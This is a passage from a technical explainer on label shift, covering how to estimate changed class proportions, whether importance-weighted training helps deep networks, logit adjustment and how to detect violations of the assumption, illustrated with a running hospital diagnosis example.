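1. Select the target examples with the most confident predictions, and count their predicted classes to get initial class shares. The fraction selected equals the classifier's lowest detection rate for any class in the source.
2. Go through the remaining examples from most to least confident. Correct each one's probabilities using the current shares, and add its most probable class to the count.
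3. Correct all the examples once more with the final shares, and count the most probable classes.

The method assumes that the classifier is fairly accurate and confident about most examples. But it depends less on calibration, because only the most probable class has to be right after each correction. On CIFAR-10, with bias-corrected temperature scaling and 4,000 calibration images, it had the lowest squared error at every strength of shift.

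| Shift | Incremental update | EM | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.00239 | 0.00281 | 0.00278 |
| Moderate | 0.00068 | 0.00087 | 0.00083 |
| Mild | 0.00041 | 0.00081 | 0.00079 |

Without any calibration, RLLS was far ahead under strong shifts, at 0.00260 against 0.00941 for the incremental update and 0.0104 for EM.

Counting the most probable classes is risky when the classes overlap. In the running example, with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the incremental update would count every flagged patient as sick and every cleared patient as healthy, so it would estimate a prevalence of 27.5% no matter how many patients the hospital had. With the poor classifier, which flags 40% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, the estimate would be 0%, because only 18% of the flagged source patients are sick and "healthy" is therefore the most probable class for everyone. EM and BBSE would both converge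 to 30%.

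## Does training with the weights produce a better classifier?

Weighted training helps when a classifier is too simple to fit every training example, or when training stops early. A large neural network trained until it makes no mistakes on its training data usually ends up much the same whatever the weights. In that case, the hospital has better options, such as correcting the network's output probabilities or retraining only its last layer.

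Estimating the error of a fixed classifier is a separate use of the weights. There the hospital weights the classifier's mistakes on held-out patients, and the reweighting identity makes the average come out right. To fit a new classifier, it puts the same weights into the training loss:

$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(y_i)\,\ell(y_i,f(x_i))$$

The classifier this search selects may still do poorly on target patients, because the identity holds only for examples the classifier was not fitted to.

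### When a model has to compromise

Suppose 100 source patients, 40 of them sick, have X-rays that a simple model can't tell apart, so it must give them all the same label. Without weights, "healthy" gives 40 errors and "sick" gives 60, so the trained model predicts "healthy". With weights of 3 for sick patients and 0.778 for healthy ones, the weighted errors are 120 for "healthy" and 47 for "sick", so the trained model predicts "sick". That is the better prediction in the target, where 72% of such patients are sick.

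Training with the weights can substantially improve the classifier. Suppose the only input is a blood measurement that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in the sick and −1 in the healthy. Logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, classifies patients as sick above a cutoff of 1.10 when trained on the source without weights. Training with the true weights lowers the cutoff to 0.42, which reduces the target error from 17.4% to 13.9%.

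Posterior correction would move the cutoff to the same place without retraining. Weighted training can do more only if the model has the wrong form. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line can't fit the data everywhere, and the weights influence where it fits badly. Weighted training can therefore also change what the classifier treats as evidence for "sick", while posterior correction changes only how much evidence it needs before it predicts "sick".

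### The 2018 correction experiments

Lipton and colleagues tried weighted training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network. On MNIST, they used half of the training data to fit the black-box predictor and half to estimate the weights, then trained the final classifier on all of it. They simulated two kinds of label shift:

- In "tweak-one" shift, one class gets a chosen share of the target and the others split the rest evenly. If ten classes are equally common in the source and one rises to 90% of the target, its weight is 9 and the others' weights are 0.11.
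- In "Dirichlet" shift, a random draw sets all the class shares at once, and a parameter controls how uneven they tend to be.

On CIFAR-10, they varied the tweaked class's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and averaged the results over all ten choices of class. For the Dirichlet shifts, they drew 20 sets of target shares at each level of severity. They compared the weighted classifier only with an unweighted one and report that the correction improved predictions.

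The 2018 gains on CIFAR-10 were real, but the networks trained for only ten epochs (passes through the data). Byrd and Lipton later ran a similar ten-class experiment for much longer. Weighting raised accuracy on the shifted test set early on, but the advantage wore off as training continued, and some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is never exactly zero. Even after a network labels every training example correctly, it can lower the loss by becoming more confident, so it isn't obvious that the weights should stop mattering.

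Byrd and Lipton took their hypothesis from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss drives the boundary towards the maximum-margin one, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain briefly why weights can't change this limit. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't move the nearest examples.

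A case with two patients shows how the effect fades. Put a sick patient at $x=1$ and a healthy one at $x=-1$, and let the classifier predict "sick" when $\theta x+b$ is positive. For correctly classified patients, cross-entropy behaves much like the simpler exponential loss, which with the running example's weights is

$$3\,e^{-(\theta+b)}+0.778\,e^{-(\theta-b)}$$

Under gradient descent with small steps, $b$ approaches $\tfrac12\log(3/0.778)=0.675$, while $\theta$ keeps growing like the logarithm of the training time. The boundary is at $-b/\theta$. When $\theta$ is 1, the boundary is close to −0.68, well towards the healthy patient, which is what the weights are meant to do. It is at −0.14 when $\theta$ reaches 5 and −0.07 when $\theta$ reaches 10, and in the limit it is halfway between the two patients, as it would be without weights. The effect of the weights fades slowly, since moving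 the boundary from −0.14 to −0.07 takes about 150 times as much training.

### Cats against dogs

Real networks aren't linear, so Byrd and Lipton checked the prediction by experiment. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. For each weighting, they trained networks from nine random starting points for 1,000 epochs. They then counted how many images each network classified as dogs among test images of cats and dogs, images of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, and random noise.

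Early in training, heavier weights on dogs produced more predictions of "dog". After enough epochs there was no clear relationship left. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random start. (The comparison flatters the weighted models slightly, because Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over the nine starts for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness.)

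A clear picture of a cat is a cat however common dogs are, so weighting should matter mainly for doubtful images. These networks were right on only 80% to 85% of test images, so there were many doubtful ones whose classification a weight of 256 could have changed. Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the training labels, which makes the true classes overlap, but weighting still had little effect because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

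The size of the remaining effect depended on other training choices:

- **L2 regularisation**, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of it. In the two-patient example, a penalty that stops $\theta$ at 5 leaves the boundary at −0.14, and one that stops it at 2 leaves it at −0.34.
- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales values inside the network during training, also preserved some of it in a deeper network. Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why.
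- **Dropout**, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Dropout doesn't stop the parameters from growing.

Byrd and Lipton find the L2 result perplexing. The importance weights are meant to reflect how much the class shares have changed, but the correction now also depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and nobody has a rule for matching the penalty to the weights.

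Subsampling behaved differently. Removing some of the images of one class made the network predict the other class more often, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't undo this. The theory suggests that this happens because removing examples can change which ones lie nearest the boundary, while weighting keeps every example.

They found the same fading in BERT, a pretrained language model, when they trained it to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the most extreme weightings took more than 100 epochs to converge, and people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. Fading is therefore a weaker objection to weighting in short fine-tuning runs, which developers use to adapt many large pretrained models. Even in the image experiments, predictions began to converge only long after the networks had fitted their training data perfectly.

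*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) mostly replicated this result. Vo trained similar cat-and-dog networks from three random starts, with weights up to 128:1. By about epoch 230, every weighting led to the same half-and-half split of predictions. L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of weighting when the training classes were balanced, but not when one class outnumbered the other. Weighting also failed to correct class imbalances of up to 16:1 in the images.

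Logistic regression can't separate the classes in artificial data shaped like two interlocking moons, and Vo found that, as expected, the weights still determined its boundary after 10,000 epochs. On an imbalanced version of the same data, weighting improved both logistic regression and a small neural network, so weighting can sometimes help even a network that can fit all its training data.

None of this affects the use of weights to estimate error. A network that makes no mistakes on its training data will still make mistakes on held-out patients, and weighting those mistakes gives a valid estimate of its target error, whether or not the weights influenced its training.

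### Changing the speed of learning

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, put the fading into a formula. For a linear classifier on separable data, let $\theta_t$ be the parameters after $t$ steps and $\theta^*$ the maximum-margin direction. Up to constants,

$$\left\|\frac{\theta_t}{\|\theta_t\|}-\theta^*\right\|\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

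Here $\gamma^*$ is the maximum margin and $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be. The Kullback-Leibler term is small when the weights, scaled to add up to 1, resemble $p^*$, which is concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. The terms that involve the weights are all in the numerator and stay fixed as $\log t$ grows. The weights can therefore affect how quickly training approaches the limit, but not the limit itself.

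Xu and colleagues show that when a straight boundary can't separate all the data, the weights have a lasting effect on the part it can't separate. This explains Vo's result for logistic regression. For neural networks that separate the data, they prove that the best achievable margin is the same for any bounded weights once regularisation becomes negligible. That conclusion no longer holds with strong regularisation or early stopping, but they warn that these measures also change the margin, so a stronger effect from the weights may not produce a better classifier.

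Their formula also implies that the weights giving the fastest convergence are large on hard examples, wherever those occur. Label-shift weights are the same for every example in a class, so there is no reason to expect them to make training converge quickly.

Class weights can still speed up the learning of rare classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it had learned common and rare digits about equally well by step 70.

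Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain this with a simplified model that has a squared loss and freely adjustable features. If common classes are $R$ times as frequent as rare ones, the slowest distinction between classes takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn as the fastest. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency reduce that factor to less than $\sqrt2$, however large $R$ is. With $R=10$, it falls from 3.2 to 1.1. Training reaches the same solution with or without the weights. They analyze learning on the training data and leave performance on new data to future work.

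### Losses that keep the effect

Wang and colleagues trace the fading to the shape of the loss. Write $m$ for an example's margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. Multiplying an exponential loss by a weight only shifts the margin:

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 3 subtracts 1.1 from the margin, which matters when margins are around 2 but not when they are around 100. If the loss is $1/m$ instead, the weight rescales the margin, since $w/m=1/(m/w)$, which matters however large the margins become. In the two-patient example, gradient descent with this loss leaves the boundary permanently at −0.22.

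Wang and colleagues therefore propose a loss that decays polynomially once an example is correctly classified by a sufficient margin. They prove that the weights still affect a linear classifier trained with this loss. They also study a label shift from an imbalanced source to a balanced target, where the data form two well-separated clusters in a very high-dimensional space. With the new loss, the target error can approach zero as the amount of data grows, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above 12.5% if the imbalance is severe.

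The proof uses weights proportional to the cube of the correct ratio rather than to the ratio itself. In the two-patient example, gradient descent with the loss $1/m$ makes each patient's margin grow in proportion to the cube root of its weight, so only cubed weights give margins in the intended ratio. Cubing the weights would move the boundary from −0.22 to −0.59.

Exaggerating the weights is the opposite of the usual advice. Kimura and Hino describe methods that make the weights less extreme to reduce noise. One of them divides the target probability by a mixture of the source and target probabilities, so an equal mixture would turn a weight of 3 into 1.5. Softening the weights protects a simple model from a few influential examples, but a flexible model responds only weakly to the weights, and exaggerating them compensates for that.

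Wang and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 cat images and 500 dog images, holding out a fifth of them for validation, and tested the networks on a balanced set. Even after the networks had fitted every training image, weighting improved accuracy with the polynomial loss, and raising the weights to the power 1.5 improved it further. Weighting made little difference with cross-entropy. Early stopping improved accuracy with both losses, but accuracy remained higher with the polynomial loss.

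The advantage over other remedies is less clear. Cross-entropy with undersampling, which discards examples of the common class, was a strong baseline. Vector-scaling loss, which scales and shifts the network's scores by amounts that depend on the class, reached only 58.6% accuracy with its published range of settings. Searching a wider range raised that by about 10 points and put it 2 points ahead of the polynomial loss, so tuning mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

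### Retraining only the last layer

A deep network's last layer is a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute. Retraining only that layer leaves far fewer parameters to fit, so the model often can't separate the training examples by class and the importance weights keep their effect.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that the weights may then need to be larger than the ratio of class shares suggests. They assume normally distributed features, a squared loss and $d$ features for $n$ examples, and they want equal error rates in both classes. If the rarer class has share $\pi$, the right weight for it, relative to the common class, is

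$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta},\qquad \delta=\frac dn$$

The first term is the usual ratio, and the second corrects for limited data. For a source with 10% sick patients and 10 useful features, the usual ratio is 9. With 1,000 patients for retraining, the formula gives 9.4, with 200 it gives 11.7, and with 100 it gives 17. With 50 patients or fewer, no weight makes the two error rates equal.

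Stromberg and colleagues tested this on pretrained image networks. One task was to tell planes from trucks when only 9% of the images showed planes. They counted two useful features, so with 20 images for retraining, the formula gives a weight of about 21 instead of 10. The larger weight produced a more balanced classifier, but the results were noisy, and 20 images include only one or two planes. With 1,000 photographs of faces, the theoretical weight did not work best. The researchers attributed this to a small shift between datasets or to poor generalisation.

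The formula shows that training with the correct importance weights can be the wrong choice, even for a linear model. It doesn't directly solve the hospital's problem, because the hospital wants the lowest error at 30% prevalence rather than equal error rates.

By the same analysis, weighting is better than discarding data. Cutting the common class down to the size of a 10% minority leaves a fifth of the examples, so the ratio of features to examples rises fivefold and both classes have higher error rates. This doesn't conflict with Byrd and Lipton's preference for subsampling, which applies to networks that can separate their training data.

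Anyone using a very large pretrained model also has to decide how much to retrain it. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model: Heavy Fine-Tuning Hurts* (2023) points to a problem with rare classes. Even under label shift, the model's features can fit a handful of training examples too closely, so the features of new examples from the same class vary more than those of the training examples.

### Adjusting the scores instead

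Posterior correction multiplies each class's probability by its weight and rescales. In terms of the network's raw scores, or logits, this means adding a constant to each:

$$z_y\;\to\;z_y+\log w(y)=z_y+\log q(y)-\log p(y)$$

In the running example, the sick class gains 1.10 and the healthy class loses 0.25. Researchers who work on long-tailed data, where a few classes are common and many are rare, call this logit adjustment. They usually want to do well on a balanced test set, so they subtract only the logarithm of each class's training share. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives this rule from Bayes' rule. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes how to extend it to any target shares and stresses that the original probabilities must be calibrated.

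According to the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), the adjustment minimises the average error per class if the probabilities are right. The survey also says that one good method of this kind is enough, because such methods don't combine. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues for subtracting the class shares implied by the model's own predictions instead of the counted shares, much as Alexandari and colleagues do for EM.

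Overconfidence can also weaken this adjustment. Suppose a network trains for so long that it gives a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain a 2% probability of disease. The correction raises that to 7%, which still classifies the patient as healthy. If temperature scaling on held-out patients finds that the scores should be divided by 3, the 2% becomes 21%, and the correction then raises it to 51%. Calibration on held-out data undoes the growth in the scores that made the weights lose their effect in training.

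Developers can also build the adjustment into training by adding $\log p(y)$ to each score inside the loss and leaving it out when predicting. The network then no longer has to learn the source shares. This shifts the margins by a constant, as weighting does under an exponential loss. Wang and colleagues point out that the adjustment is ineffective without regularisation or early stopping.

According to *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026), the field has been moving from resampling towards logit adjustment. The paper objects that a fixed correction for each class may do little for the features a network learns, especially early in training, and proposes weights that also depend on the network's confidence in each example. The concern is plausible, because Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that class weights help rare classes most early in training.

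### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | When the evidence favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted training, stopped early | Held-out labelled data to choose when to stop | Simple models, short fine-tuning runs, rare classes that are slow to learn |
| Resampling | Plenty of examples in the rarest class | Large training sets that the network can fit perfectly |
| Weighted polynomial loss | Control over training, and tuning of the weights | Networks that will train until they fit everything |
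| Logit adjustment during training | The source shares, and early stopping or regularisation | Retraining for a balanced target |
| Last-layer retraining with weights | Access to the network's features, and fresh labelled data | Large pretrained networks with few labels |
| Posterior correction | Calibrated probabilities and estimated target shares | Finished classifiers, or class shares that may change again |

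Posterior correction is the natural starting point for the hospital because it takes almost no effort and the hospital can redo it whenever prevalence changes. It can't help if the vendor's software outputs only flags. In the target, 87% of flagged patients and 8% of cleared ones are sick, so both decisions are already right more often than not, and the correction wouldn't change either.

Resampling to the target's proportions would keep all 100 sick patients but only 233 of the 900 healthy ones. Discarding two-thirds of the data is a serious loss with 1,000 patients, though much less so with a million.

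The hospital can compare these classifiers by their weighted error on held-out source patients, and use the same figure to decide when to stop training. With 1,000 held-out patients, an improvement as large as the one from 17.4% to 13.9% should be visible, but one of half a percentage point could easily be chance.

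## What happens when the classes themselves change, or the proportions keep moving?

Suppose the hospital replaces its X-ray machine. Prevalence stays at 10% and the classifier still detects 80% of the sick, but with the new scanner it wrongly flags 15% of the healthy instead of 5%. It now flags 21.5% of patients. BBSE still uses the old false positive rate of 5%, so it estimates a prevalence of (0.215 − 0.05)/0.75 = 22% and a target error of 8.3%, although the true error is 15.5%.

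Acting on the estimate would make the predictions worse. Posterior correction with a weight of 2.2 for the sick would make the classifier more likely to call a patient sick, and it already raises too many false alarms. Collecting data from more patients wouldn't fix the estimate, because it converges to 22%.

The estimated error can fall while the true error rises. If the new scanner instead cut the detection rate from 80% to 60%, the classifier would flag 10.5% of patients. BBSE would estimate prevalence at 7.3% and the error at 6.1%, slightly below the original 6.5%, while the true error would have risen to 8.5%.

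The predicted labels can't reveal either fault. With $k$ classes, BBSE has $k$ equations and $k$ unknown weights, so fitting the weights leaves no equations to check the fit. The only possible warning is an absurd answer, such as a negative weight, and in this example any flagged share between 5% and 80% gives plausible weights.

### What unlabelled data can check

A check on the label shift assumption has to use more of the input than the predicted label. Lipton and colleagues describe one in an appendix. As in kernel mean matching, a kernel supplies a long list of features $\phi(x)$, and the hospital computes how far apart their reweighted source average and their target average are:

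$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(y_i)\,\phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\phi(x'_j)\Big\|^2$$

Here the $x_i$ are source inputs and the $x'_j$ are target inputs. If label shift holds, this distance should be about what chance would produce, given the two sample sizes and the uncertainty in the weights. A much larger distance means the classes have changed in some way other than their proportions.

The simplest version is the earlier check with a second, stricter threshold. Suppose the new scanner raises the share of healthy patients flagged at that threshold from 1% to 2%, while the share of sick patients flagged stays at 50%. The source data, weighted by BBSE, predict that 11.8% of target patients will exceed the stricter threshold, but only 6.8% do. With 1,000 patients in each sample, that gap is nearly four standard errors.

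A check like this can miss a violation if the features don't respond to it or the sample is small. *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025) tests for label shift between two patient populations, each with some known survival times. The paper takes the resulting p-value of 0.104 as support for the assumption. That reading is generous, because finding no clear violation is reassuring only if the test would have detected one large enough to matter.

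Some violations cannot be detected from the inputs. Suppose the new scanner has a defect that makes 13.3% of healthy X-rays look exactly like those of sick patients. The classifier flags 80% of these and 5% of the other healthy ones, so it again flags 15% of healthy X-rays overall. But the target X-rays now have the same distribution as if 22% of patients were sick and the scanner were fine, so no test on unlabelled X-rays could distinguish the two situations, however many X-rays the hospital had.

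*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) draws the general conclusion that nobody can verify such assumptions without target labels.

### What a few target labels add

A few labels can show whether BBSE's estimate is right when unlabelled data can't. If its estimate of 22% were right, 82% of flagged patients would be sick, but with the faulty scanner only 37% are. If the hospital checked the diagnoses of 20 randomly chosen flagged patients, it should find about 16 sick in the first case and about 7 in the second. This check works even when the faulty X-rays are perfect imitations.

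For labels that arrive one at a time, Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, proposes a test of whether they support a correction chosen in advance. The hospital starts with a score of 1. For each labelled target patient, it multiplies the score by the corrected probability of that patient's true label, divided by the original probability:

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^t\frac{w(y_i)}{\sum_y w(y)\,p(y\mid x_i)}$$

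If the original probabilities are right, each factor averages 1, and the chance that the score ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore check the score after every patient without raising the false alarm rate.

With BBSE's weights of 2.2 and 0.867, the score grows by a factor of 1.28 when a flagged patient turns out to be sick and halves when a flagged patient turns out to be healthy. If prevalence had really risen to 22%, the score would pass 20 after about 100 labelled patients. If the scanner is faulty instead, the score typically shrinks by about 8% per patient, so the hospital would almost certainly never confirm the correction.

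The hospital must set the weights before it sees the labels used in the test, but it can estimate those weights with BBSE on an earlier batch. Confirmation shows only that the corrected probabilities predict better than the original ones. It doesn't prove label shift, and Choi warns that it doesn't prove the weights right either, since weights that point in the right direction but are too large or too small can also pass. Choi's simulations use numerical labels rather than classes.

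### A class with no source examples

The classes change when, for example, a new illness appears. BBSE has no column for it in the confusion matrix, so it attributes those patients to the old classes. In the earlier example, where 5% of target patients had a new condition, suppose the classifier flags all of them as having the old disease. BBSE then estimates the old disease's prevalence at 34.8% and the classifier's error at 10.2%, but the true values are 28.5% and 14.0%.

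Elkan and Noto, among others, have worked on problems in which a new class appears while the known classes look the same as before. In the simplest case, the hospital has labelled examples of healthy patients only, and the target mixes healthy patients with an unknown group. Suppose 60% of healthy X-rays show a certain pattern, and 57% of target X-rays do. Then at most 95% of the target can be healthy, because 95% × 60% = 57%, which already accounts for every target X-ray with the pattern.

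The share of healthy patients is exactly 95% only if the unknown group never shows the pattern. Without an assumption like this, unlabelled data give only an upper limit on that share, because a new illness whose X-rays all look healthy would go undetected.

### Classes that change their appearance

More often, the inputs within the known classes change slightly. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) points out that the label shift assumption can fail even when disease prevalence changes, which is the standard example of label shift. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive tests changed at the same time as the treatment protocols, the ages of those infected and the virus itself.

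They define *relaxed label shift* to cover such cases. The class shares may change in any way, but the distribution within each class may move only a short distance:

$$\max_y\; D\big(p(x\mid y),\,q(x\mid y)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Garg and colleagues leave the measure of distance $D$ open, and admit that a small $\varepsilon$ is hard to verify with limited data. They also say that a mathematical account of how label shift estimators behave under violations is still missing. For two classes and BBSE, though, some algebra is enough. If the detection rate changes by $\Delta s$ and the false positive rate by $\Delta a$, then in the running example

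$$\text{estimated error}-\text{true error}=1.2\,\pi\,\Delta s-0.8\,(1-\pi)\,\Delta a$$

For the faulty scanner this gives −0.8 × 0.9 × 0.10, or −7.2 percentage points. If neither rate can have changed by more than 2 points, the estimated error is off by at most 2.4 points. A hospital that can put a plausible limit on the changes can therefore still use BBSE and widen its margin of error accordingly.

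*Generalised label shift* loosens the assumption in a different way, by letting the raw inputs change as long as some features computed from them keep the same distribution within each class. If the new scanner only made images brighter, features that did not depend on brightness would qualify. Such features are difficult to find without target labels.

Domain-adversarial training, a popular approach, learns features from which a second network can't distinguish source from target. This causes errors when the class shares differ. If the features have the same distribution in both populations, any classifier built on them flags the same share of patients in both. Suppose 10% of patients are sick in the source and 30% in the target. A classifier that is perfect in the source flags 10% of patients in the target too, so the sick patients it misses make up at least 20% of the target population.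 Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore proposed weighting the source examples by class before matching the features.

In other cases, only the labels and a few known features shift, and the distribution of everything else given those labels and features stays the same. The earlier example of older and younger patients is one such case. If all patients were treated as one group, BBSE would estimate a prevalence of 27.6% instead of 30%.

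Running BBSE separately in each age group removes the error. Suppose the target's 1,000 patients include 240 sick and 350 healthy older patients, and 60 sick and 350 healthy younger ones. The classifier flags 31.4% of the older group and 17.4% of the younger. Solving the flagged-share equation with each group's own detection rate, 70% for the older and 90% for the younger, recovers the correct counts of 240 and 60 sick patients. As before, this works only if the hospital knows that age matters.

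### When anything may have changed

If the hospital can't tell what changed, the weight has to depend on both the input and the label. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, estimate weights $w(x,y)=q(x,y)/p(x,y)$ without assuming a particular type of shift. The type usually can't be identified from unlabelled data alone, so they require two small sets of target examples with different, known class shares.

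Two such sets can replace labels. Suppose 60% of the patients in one ward are sick and 10% in another. The distribution of X-rays among the sick is then 1.8 times the first ward's distribution minus 0.8 times the second's, because the healthy patients cancel out. With the faulty scanner, the classifier flags 54% of the first ward and 21.5% of the second, so its detection rate is 1.8 × 54% − 0.8 × 21.5% = 80%. The same calculation for the healthy gives a false-positive rate of 1.2 × 21.5% − 0.2 × 54% = 15%, which reveals the fault.

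Kumagai and colleagues use this cancellation to estimate the weights and to train a two-class model on the weighted source data and the few target examples. Ordinary labelled data are the special case in which one set is entirely sick and the other entirely healthy. The method relies heavily on the known class shares being correct. If the first ward were really 50% sick, the hospital would get the wrong rates with no sign of the error.

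Sometimes the cause of the change is known. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish a change in the population from a fault in how a system records it. Their example is a music service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because customers listen less, or because a broken database join fills in zeros.

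The table gives the average error of each estimate of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that combines precision and detection rate. Importance weighting (by input features, not by class) assumes that the population changed, while optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the recording changed.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
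|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, applying either correction was worse than applying none. Leest and colleagues instead reproduce the known fault on labelled reference data, then adjust for the change in population. Separating the two causes generally improved their estimates on real datasets with simulated faults.

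The hospital could correct its estimates by working in the same order. If it rescanned some labelled healthy patients on the new machine, it would find the false positive rate of 15%. With that rate, BBSE gives a prevalence of (0.215 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15) = 10%, which is correct, and an error of 15.5%. The hospital would also learn that restoring the old image quality would bring the error back to 6.5%.

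### Does correcting the proportions still help?

These examples don't show how much real changes in how classes look undo the benefit of correcting for class shares. To measure this, Garg and colleagues built a benchmark in 2023 from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including tumour slides from different hospitals and hospital readmission records from different periods. The datasets gave 56 pairs of source and target populations whose classes look different for natural reasons.

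The class shares in these pairs barely differ, so the researchers resampled the target data to create shifts of varying severity, for a total of 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models with 13 methods for adapting to unlabelled target data. Some methods align features, some train on the model's own guesses for target examples, and some adjust only a few parameters of an already trained model.

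Most of the methods beat ordinary source training when the class shares stayed about the same. Under the most severe shifts in class shares, all but one of the popular ones did worse than ordinary training on the image datasets. The team then added two corrections:

- **Resampling.** During training, they drew equal numbers from every class, using the model's guesses as labels for target examples.
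- **Reweighting.** After training, they estimated the target's class shares with a label shift method such as RLLS and applied posterior correction.

Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when the class proportions stayed the same. They also beat methods designed for relaxed label shift, including the weighted feature matching of Tachet des Combes and colleagues. Under severe shifts, those methods were often less accurate than ordinary training on source data.

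For three of the methods, reweighting slightly lowered accuracy on images when the class shares had hardly changed, presumably because errors in the estimated shares outweighed the benefit. No method did best in every case, but on text, ordinary source training followed by reweighting did best overall.

This is fairly strong evidence that a rough correction for class shares is worth making even when label shift doesn't hold exactly. But it applies to adjusting a classifier, where the weights only have to move predictions in the right direction. Garg and colleagues measured accuracy and the error in the estimated shares. They did not test whether reweighted source data predict the target error, which requires the error within each class to stay the same. The results of Li and colleagues on street scenes from two cities, where even the true weights gave too little coverage, suggest more caution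 when estimating target error.

### How far back to look

Even when the distribution of features within each class stays the same, the class proportions in the target may change too quickly to measure. A hospital that estimates prevalence from recent patients has to choose how far back to go. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window includes more patients but makes the estimate more out of date.

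Suppose 50 patients arrive each day, and prevalence is now around 30% and rising by 0.2 percentage points a day. If we ignore errors in the confusion matrix, estimates from different windows compare as follows.

| Window | Average lag behind today's prevalence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 points | 8.4 points |
| 15 days | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 90 days | 8.9 points | 0.9 points |

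The best window here is about 15 days. If $c$ is the daily change, $m$ the number of patients a day and $v$ the variance contributed by one patient, the lag is about $cL/2$ for a window of $L$ days and the variance is $v/(mL)$. The sum of the squared lag and the variance is smallest at

$$L=\left(\frac{2v}{m\,c^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

If prevalence rose twice as fast, the best window would shrink to about 10 days. With eight times as many patients, it would halve.

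When the class proportions jump only occasionally, the hospital could test for a shift before correcting, but running an ordinary 5% test every day would produce about 18 false alarms a year. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) presents a test designed for continuous monitoring. It uses the classifier's predictions and the label shift assumption to approximate how much more probable the recent data are if the proportions have changed than if they have not.

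### Learning from one patient at a time

The formula for the best window depends on how fast the proportions change, which the hospital doesn't know. Online methods update the correction after every patient or small batch and are designed to work well at any speed of change.

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that BBSE can give an unbiased estimate of the class shares from a single unlabelled example. In the running example, a flagged patient gives an estimated prevalence of (1 − 0.05)/0.75 = 127%, and a cleared one gives −7%. Neither is a possible prevalence, but when 30% of patients are sick, the expected value of the estimate is exactly 30%. Combined with the class-wise errors, these estimates also give an unbiased estimate of any fixed classifier's current error.

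Wu and colleagues keep the original classifier and change only the class shares used in posterior correction. One algorithm, follow the history, sets the shares to the average of all the estimates so far. The other, online gradient descent, adjusts them slightly after each new patient, in the direction that lowers the estimated error.

They judge each algorithm by *regret*, its average error minus that of the best single set of class shares chosen with knowledge of the whole period. Over $T$ rounds, the regret of both algorithms shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. The proof for gradient descent assumes that the error is a convex function of the chosen shares, which they found to be only approximately true.

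A fixed benchmark is easy to beat when the target keeps changing. Suppose prevalence in the blood measurement example from the discussion of weighted training is 10% for half the year and 30% for the other half. The uncorrected classifier has an average error of 12.2%, and the best fixed correction, which assumes 20% throughout, lowers this to 11.2%. An algorithm could have zero regret by this definition with an error of 11.2%, even though a correction that changes with prevalence reaches 10.4%.

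### Competing with a moving benchmark

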